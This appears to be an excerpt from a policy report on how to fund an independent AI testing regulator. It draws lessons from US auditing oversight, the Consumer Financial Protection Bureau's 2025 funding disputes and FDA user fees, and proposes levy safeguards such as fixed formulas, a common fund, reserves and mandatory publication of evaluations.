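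After the accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom, a 2002 US law required public companies to pay a charge, based mostly on their market value, to fund the country's accounting standards board and a new board that inspects auditors. The standards board no longer had to ask accounting firms for donations.

That arrangement protects well against the companies, but less well against the government. The SEC appoints the inspection board's members and approves its budget. In July 2025 the SEC's new chairman asked the board's head, Erica Williams, to resign, and she did. A monitoring group for AI standards could have the same weakness if all its American members worked for the president. Including members from allied governments would make it harder for one country to take control.

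### The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau

Congress tried to protect the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which it created after the 2008 crisis, by keeping it out of the annual budget. The bureau gets its money from the Federal Reserve, and its director requests the amount needed each year, up to a legal limit. In 2024 the Supreme Court upheld the arrangement by seven votes to two, ruling that Congress only had to identify a source of money and what the agency could spend it on.

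In February 2025, the bureau's acting director, Russell Vought, asked the Federal Reserve for no money, saying that the bureau's balance of about $712 million was more than it needed. In July, Congress lowered the bureau's annual funding limit from 12% to 6.5% of the Federal Reserve's 2009 operating expenses, adjusted for inflation. This reduced the maximum from about $820 million to roughly $450 million.

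The administration then argued that the bureau could not ask for more money while the Federal Reserve was making losses. A federal judge rejected this reading of the law at the end of December 2025, and Vought requested money again the following month. By then the bureau had stopped much of its work, and its leaders had tried to dismiss most of its staff.

The bureau's opponents attacked its funding in three ways that could also be used against a levy on AI companies: a director could decline to collect the levy, Congress could lower its limit, or government lawyers could reinterpret the statute. Money from outside the annual budget did give the bureau more than a decade of steady income, including the four years of Trump's first presidency. It made cuts harder for opponents, but only until they controlled both the agency and Congress.

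The table compares the four sources, assuming that Congress passes a clear law for each.

| | Appropriation | Levy | Fee per review | Self-regulatory organisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enough money? | Possible, but not so far | Yes, for frontier developers | Only for testing before release | Yes |
| Stable? | Congress decides each year | Yes, unless a large payer leaves | No, income follows releases | As stable as its levy |
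| Free from companies? | Mostly | Depends on the formula | Rewards speed and repeat business | Weakest if members help set the tests |
| Free from politicians? | No | Partly | Partly | Partly, through distance from the government |
| Legally sound? | Strongest | Good, if the law sets the formula | Good for a service to the payer | Needs public review of its decisions |

### Safeguards for a levy

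Setting a multi-year funding formula in law would stop companies from bargaining over the budget every time a test went badly. Making the amount grow with the work is harder. If testing costs rose by 20% a year and the levy rose only with inflation of 3%, a regulator that started with $100 million would need $249 million after five years but receive $116 million. The formula could instead base the levy on the number of frontier models and the measured cost of testing each one, with an outside auditor checking the figures.

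The companies should pay into a common fund, like the pool that paid Gujarat's auditors, so that no team's budget depends on the model it is testing. The law should also make collection automatic. If the levy depended on a request from the director, as the consumer bureau's money does, one unsympathetic appointee could stop it.

Companies will need to discuss some practical matters with the regulator, such as how to protect an unreleased model, but they shouldn't negotiate over what the tests look for, how long testers may spend or what counts as a failure. Congress could avoid a bargain like the FDA's with drug companies by setting the levy without promising the payers anything.

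A reserve would protect the regulator if a large developer failed or left. With the 30% cap in the example, losing A would leave a gap of $30 million until the regulator could bill the others. Saving that much over three years would add $10 million a year to the levy, or 10%. But officials can also use an unspent balance to justify cutting an agency's income, as Vought did. The law could keep the levy at its normal rate until the reserve reaches a stated size, and bar officials from using the reserve as a reason to collect nothing.

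CAISI kept all its funding but lost its right to publish, so a levy alone would not protect a regulator's findings. Congress could require the regulator to publish a summary of every evaluation within a fixed time, with a classified annex for details that might help attackers. The president could still dismiss the director, but an order to publish nothing would break the law, and members of Congress would know that a report was missing.

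Congress could appropriate a minimum amount each year, called a floor, to pay for standards and for tests of foreign models whose developers pay no levy. The FDA loses drug companies' fees if its appropriation falls below a floor. That rule helps protect the agency's budget because the companies would lobby against a cut that delayed their products. AI developers don't need approval to release a model in the United States, so some might welcome a cut that also cancelled their levy. An AI regulator's levy should therefore continue even when Congress appropriates less than the floor.
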